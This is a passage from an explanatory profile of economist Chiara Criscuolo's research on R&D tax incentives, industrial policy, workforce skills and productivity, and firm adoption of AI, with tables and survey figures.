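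In *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025), Criscuolo and her three co-authors set out to explain the disagreement. They applied MultiProd's distributed method to research surveys and tax records from 19 countries for 2000 to 2021. Firms can change their own tax price by changing how much research they do, so the team calculated how each new set of tax rules would have affected firms if their research had stayed the same. The British subsidy study used a similar idea.

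They found that in an average country and industry, fewer than half of the firms doing research received any tax relief. Earlier international studies had assumed that every eligible firm claimed it. If a tax break cuts the price of research by 10% but only half of firms use it, the average price falls by 5%. A researcher who assumes the full 10% will underestimate the response by half. Accounting for the firms that received no relief raised the estimated elasticity by about 60%.

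The rest of the explanation is mostly firm size.

| Firm size | Elasticity | Share of research spending in an average industry |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −1.3 | 14% |
| Medium | −1.0 | 26% |
| Large | −0.3 (not statistically significant) | 60% |

A study that counts every firm equally will produce a high figure, because most firms that do research are small or medium-sized, whereas a national total depends mainly on large firms. Weighting the three elasticities by their shares of spending gives about −0.6, close to what the national studies found. Firms that do a lot of research for their size also responded less, and the effect was close to zero for large firms of this kind, although they receive much of the relief in most countries.

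Overall, Appelt and colleagues estimate that a dollar of relief brings about 60 cents of additional research. The relief can still be worthwhile because other firms learn from the results. They cite an earlier estimate that research earns 21% for the firm that pays for it and 55% for society. But each dollar of relief would produce more research if less of it paid for work firms would have done anyway. According to the paper's appendix, most countries subsidise research from the first dollar, not just increases over past spending. Appelt and colleagues recommend ceilings on claims, better rates for small firms and simpler paperwork.

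Small firms may respond more because they find it harder to borrow. Consistent with this, the effect was especially strong for young firms, and firm size made no difference to spending on research buildings and machinery, which can serve as security for a loan. Age may therefore matter more than size. Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedláček (2025), in *The Bang for the Buck*, found that young firms, not small ones, add most to economic growth per dollar of research incentives. The 2021 draft on Law 488 also found that subsidies to younger firms were more cost-effective. A government that favours small firms will help many that are old and have no plans to grow.

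### Criscuolo's position and the wider debate

Criscuolo has taken these questions to a policy audience mainly through Bruegel. She contributed to its 2023 volume on European industrial policy, *Sparking Europe's new industrial revolution*, and discussed industrial strategies for the green transition on its podcast in January 2024. According to Bruegel's summary of the podcast, industrial policy need not conflict with competition, but governments should design it so that it does not slow structural change (the movement of workers and capital from declining activities to growing ones) or the entry and growth of new firms. Her study of the British subsidy gives a reason for this warning, since the scheme created jobs partly by keeping less productive plants larger than they would otherwise have been.

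In March 2025 she took part in a Bruegel event called "The one promise and many perils of resurgent industrial policy". The title is more pessimistic than the podcast summary, but the organisers wrote it and it may not reflect her view. The recommendations in her papers are a better guide to what she thinks. In them, she accepts that governments will subsidise firms and concentrates on which firms should get the money.

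Other economists are more optimistic. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik argue that older research mostly reported hard-to-interpret correlations, and that newer studies with better methods are generally more favourable. They also re-examine East Asia's industrial policies and point out that governments now have many tools besides subsidies. The British study fits their account, because a simple comparison would have understated the subsidy's effect on jobs.

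*The Textbook Case for Industrial Policy* is more sceptical. It examines an old argument for subsidies, that a country gains by shifting workers into industries that become more productive as they grow. The paper finds that there are such industries in manufacturing, but that the gains from supporting them are below 1% of GDP on average and always smaller than the gains from the best possible trade policy. Juhász and her co-authors mainly ask whether policies had the effects governments wanted, so both papers could be right. An estimate based on economies of scale also leaves out other reasons for a subsidy, such as finding work for unemployed people in poor areas, which was the aim of Regional Selective Assistance.

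## Skills, digital technology and AI in firms

A firm gains little from new software without people who can use it. Suppose two wholesalers buy the same sales-forecasting program. One has clean records of past orders, an analyst who can tell when a forecast looks wrong, and branch managers who are free to change what they order. The other keeps patchy records and refers every decision to head office. Only the first is likely to gain much. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the things a firm needs besides the technology itself, such as skilled staff, data, other software and good management. Criscuolo has studied them since her years in London.

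### Computers and reorganisation in British firms

In a 2007 discussion paper, Gustavo Crespi, Criscuolo and Haskel examined whether British firms gained more from information technology (IT) if they reorganised the business as well. In simplified form, such a test estimates:

productivity growth = *a* + *b* × IT + *c* × R + *d* × (IT × R)

Here R is 1 for a firm that reorganised and 0 for one that did not. An extra unit of IT adds *b* to growth in a firm that does not reorganise and *b* + *d* in one that does. If *d* is positive, IT and reorganisation are complements.

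The researchers found a link between IT investment and reorganisation. When they left reorganisation out of the analysis, IT seemed to earn very high returns, but when they included it, those returns fell sharply. Other kinds of investment showed no such link with reorganisation, so the result probably doesn't just reflect good firms doing more of everything. US-owned firms were the most likely to reorganise, followed by other foreign-owned firms and then British ones. This may explain part of the American lead that Criscuolo had found in her thesis.

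### The human side of productivity

In slides for a later talk on skills and digital change, Criscuolo noted that technology was becoming cheaper, so something else had to explain why weaker firms lagged behind. Her main evidence on what that might be comes from *The human side of productivity*, which she wrote for the OECD in 2021 with Gal, Nicoletti and Timo Leidecker. It uses records that link firms to their employees in ten countries. The records cover parts of the period from 2000 to 2019 and, in most countries, include every firm with at least ten employees.

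Frontier firms in this paper are the most productive 10% in each industry within a country. The authors compared them with medium performers, those between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which were about a third as productive. They estimated how output per worker varied with the make-up of the workforce among firms of similar size in the same industry and year. They then calculated how much more a medium firm would produce if its workforce looked like that of a frontier firm.

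Changes in skills, management structure, and diversity of gender and cultural background were together enough to close about a third of the productivity gap with the frontier (31% in Criscuolo's slides), compared with 20% for capital. Skills alone account for less than that third. If a firm starts at a third of the frontier's productivity, closing 31% of the gap in logarithms would raise its output per worker by about 40%. In a related calculation, changing only the managers closed 16% of the gap, and changing both managers and other staff closed 35%.

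Highly skilled people made up about a third of the workforce at the most productive firms, twice their share at the least productive. About half of the staff at the top firms had medium skills and a fifth had low skills. The top German firms relied more on medium-skilled workers than top firms in other countries, possibly because of Germany's training system. A firm that simply hired more graduates would therefore not closely match the mix of skills at the most productive firms.

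These estimates describe productive firms, but they are weaker evidence of what made those firms productive. A profitable firm can afford better staff, and good managers may both attract skilled people and raise output in other ways. The authors could account for differences in capital in only four countries, where doing so hardly changed the results. About half of the gap remains unexplained, and they suspect that much of this unexplained half comes from intangible assets that are harder to measure.

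The sequel, *Human capital at work* (2024), by Criscuolo, Gal and Lukas Freund, uses administrative records from Portugal. Large firms paid more, and over half of the difference was due to their employing more skilled workers. The MultiProd study of pay gaps had left open the role of workers' skills. In Portugal, people also earned more when they worked alongside highly skilled colleagues.

Criscuolo, Gal, Leidecker, Nicoletti and Francesco Losma also surveyed managers and workers in 25 countries about telework during the pandemic. Both groups were broadly positive and thought two or three days a week at home was ideal. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure output.

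### Criscuolo's papers on AI

Criscuolo has co-written at least three papers on AI. In *What technologies are at the core of AI?* (2023), she, Calvino, Hélène Dernis and Lea Samek identified AI-related patents protected in the United States between 2000 and 2018. They counted a patent as "core" if many later AI patents cited it. General AI methods, robotics, computer vision and recognition systems appeared consistently among the core patents, and deep learning and autonomous driving became more prominent towards the end of the period. Core patents also drew on and influenced a wider range of fields than other patents. Citations show what inventors built on but are a poor guide to what ordinary firms use. They also leave out research that scientists published but did not patent.

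A second 2023 paper, *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*, covers online job advertisements from 2019 to 2022. Criscuolo was one of eight authors, led by Francesca Borgonovi. Demand for AI skills grew quickly, but fewer than 1% of advertisements listed them, and most of those were in information and communication technology (ICT) and professional services. Calvino (2026) notes in the slides *AI, human capital and productivity* that in the United States, the ten firms in each industry that advertised the most AI jobs were more likely than other AI employers to seek leadership, innovation and problem-solving as well as technical skills. Job advertisements are a poor guide to AI use in general, because a firm that buys a finished AI product may never need to hire an AI specialist.

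The third paper examines which staff a firm needs before it adopts AI. It appeared in 2024 as *The role of human capital for AI adoption* and then in a journal as *Human after all* (Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues, 2025). The authors linked a survey of about 9,000 French firms to records of their employees' occupations. In 2018, 11% of firms with ten or more employees used AI, mostly to make forecasts or classify data. ICT engineers made up 6% of the workforce at firms that used AI and 1.5% at firms that didn't.

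A firm might hire engineers because it has adopted AI, so the authors predicted each firm's 2018 workforce from its workforce in 2011, when few firms in France could have used AI. ICT engineers were the only occupation whose share reliably predicted adoption. Raising that share by ten percentage points increased the probability of using AI by about 1.5 percentage points. The result held in services but not in manufacturing, and it held both for firms that bought AI and for firms that built it.

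Using 2011 data makes it unlikely that AI adoption caused the hiring. But a firm that employed many ICT engineers in 2011 may also have had better managers or better data, and these could have led it to adopt AI later. The authors accounted for sales, broadband and several kinds of business software, but they had no direct measure of management. They also repeated the analysis without the most productive firms, the largest firms and those with the most engineers, and found similar effects.

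Fontanelli and colleagues then calculated how many more engineers France would need for firms without AI to match AI users in their sector. They arrived at about 216,000, more than half of the existing number. The tenth of non-users most likely to adopt AI would need 45,000. France trains about 5,500 ICT engineers a year, so training even 45,000 would take about eight years.

The same calculation implies that filling this apparently severe shortage would do little to increase adoption. Hiring all 216,000 engineers would raise the average probability of adoption by only 0.51 percentage points, or fewer than 800 additional adopters among the roughly 150,000 firms that were not using AI. The 2024 version gave a higher estimate of 0.81 points, probably because it did not compare firms sector by sector. The authors argue that effects are small when a technology is new and few firms use it. That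 is plausible, but the 2018 data do not show that a shortage of engineers was the main obstacle to adoption.

### Were AI users more productive already?

The best-known comparison of AI users with other firms is *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (2023), which Criscuolo's colleagues Calvino and Luca Fontanelli wrote without her. They applied the same code to official surveys in 11 countries. Large firms and, to some extent, young firms used AI more, and AI users tended to be more productive.

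This doesn't mean that AI made them productive. Suppose a firm produces €120,000 per worker and its rival €100,000, and only the first then adopts AI. Even if AI has no effect, a survey the following year will show the AI user 20% ahead. This is selection, as when multinationals bought plants that were already productive. It is a serious problem here because productive firms are more likely to have the money, data and staff to try something new.

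Calvino and Fontanelli found that the productivity advantage of AI users shrank considerably once they accounted for ICT skills, digital infrastructure and other technologies. Calvino interprets this as a sign that firms that are already more digital and competitive are more likely to adopt AI. But French firms that developed their own AI, which made up less than 3% of French firms in 2018, remained more productive after these adjustments and a correction for this selection. In a VoxEU column, Calvino and Fontanelli recommended credit, competition and better digital infrastructure as well as skills.

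*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, by Calvino, Hélder Costa and Daniel Haerle, extended the comparison to 15 countries in 2026, using surveys from 2017 to 2023. Criscuolo is thanked for comments but is again not an author. Large firms were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar small firms. Before accounting for complementary assets, Calvino, Costa and Haerle found that AI users had a productivity advantage ranging from 7.7% in France to 31% in Belgium. After they accounted for these assets, the advantage was statistically significant in only two of ten countries.

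That result could mean that the other assets raised productivity and AI contributed little. It could also mean that AI raised productivity only in firms that had those assets, in which case adjusting for them removes part of AI's real effect. Distinguishing between the two would require an experiment or following the same firms before and after they adopted AI. The measure of productivity, sales per employee, is also crude because it ignores what a firm spends on materials.

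Experiments can avoid the selection problem because researchers decide who gets the technology. In a 2025 review, Calvino, Jelmer Reijerink and Samek covered more than 80 experimental studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They report useful gains across the fields they covered, but the gains depended on the task and on the user's expertise and trust in the tool. A gain on one task may not raise a whole firm's productivity if the rest of the work takes as long as before.

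### After generative AI

Criscuolo's main AI results come from data that predate the spread of generative AI. The French survey covers 2018, the patent data end in 2018, and the job advertisement data end in 2022. Even the 15-country study captures little of that spread. The share of firms using AI across the OECD rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026).

AI adoption rose in firms of every size, according to figures in *SME AI adoption gap widens* from the International Council for Small Business.

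| Firm size | Using AI in 2023 | Using AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% |

The gap in AI use between large and small firms grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. Over the same period, large firms went from being more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI to three times as likely. Small firms are therefore catching up in relative terms but falling further behind in percentage points. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* that the OECD expects a gap to remain in 2030, when adoption among large firms could be nearly 80% above the average for all firms. In 2025 it was about 160% above the average.

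The new figures make a shortage of engineers look less important for basic AI adoption. The share of firms using AI more than doubled in two years, much faster than universities could have trained specialists. Some of the fastest growth in 2025 was in construction (59%) and in accommodation and food services (62.5%), though from low levels. In the French data, ICT engineers made up less than 0.1% of the workforce in construction and utilities, both in firms that used AI and in firms that didn't.

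Small firms now seem to use AI mainly by buying finished products. This was the most common approach in OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), a non-representative survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. The firms still reported skills gaps, lack of time and maintenance costs. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that, in a separate study of euro-area firms, those using little or no AI cited a lack of relevant skills more often than any other obstacle. For these firms, knowing which tasks to give a chatbot and how to check its answers could matter more than having an ICT engineer's skills.

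Data can also be the scarce asset. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant and applied it to 200,000 pages of its own documents about moving clients between software systems. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. This is only one case, but it fits the idea of complementary assets well, because competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's documents.

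Most firms have seen much smaller effects so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years and more than 90% reported none on employment. These results could mean that firms bought the technology before making the other changes it requires, or that they barely used it. The executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

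The survey's adoption rate is more than three times the OECD's, mainly because measured adoption depends heavily on the question and on who answers it. Castellacci cites American research in which 7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% said they used it in any business function. Comparing the OECD's early figures with a recent executive survey would greatly exaggerate the speed of adoption.

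Executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, on average raising productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. American employees instead expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Yotzov and colleagues note that the forecasts leave out jobs at firms that do not yet exist and any jobs that would follow if higher productivity made people richer.

### Criscuolo's public statements on AI

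Criscuolo wrote the column *Generative AI And Productivity* with Calvino while she was still running the OECD division. They say the technology could significantly reshape economies and societies, and discuss its challenges as well as its opportunities. A brief search found no statement by her on AI safety or catastrophic risk, but it was too limited to rule one out.

Her position on diffusion has changed little since before the AI boom. In the 2021 blog post *Catching up to the frontier through the Human Side of Productivity*, she, Nicoletti, Gal and Leidecker argued that governments should help less productive firms adopt the practices of the best. In the French study, she and her co-authors suggest that AI may complement highly skilled workers rather than replace them, at least while firms use it mainly for prediction. Data on which firms adopted AI in 2018 cannot test this, because they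 do not show what happened to workers afterwards.

Her comments on competition mostly concern digital technology in general. In *The human side of productivity*, she and her co-authors note that in many digital industries, a firm with slightly better quality can win much of the market. Successful firms may also find it easier to hire and keep scarce talent, which would make it harder for others to catch up. If AI has the same effects, cheaper software alone would not be enough to help small firms.

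She recommends better education, more training for adults and better matching of workers to jobs. The case for education is fairly strong, since Calvino, Costa and Haerle found in a 2026 study that a more educated workforce was associated with greater use of AI in Denmark, the Netherlands and Portugal. The evidence for training is weaker, since firms that trained their staff in ICT were more likely to use AI in only two of the five countries with data. Firms that already used other digital technologies, by contrast, were more likely to use AI in all nine countries.
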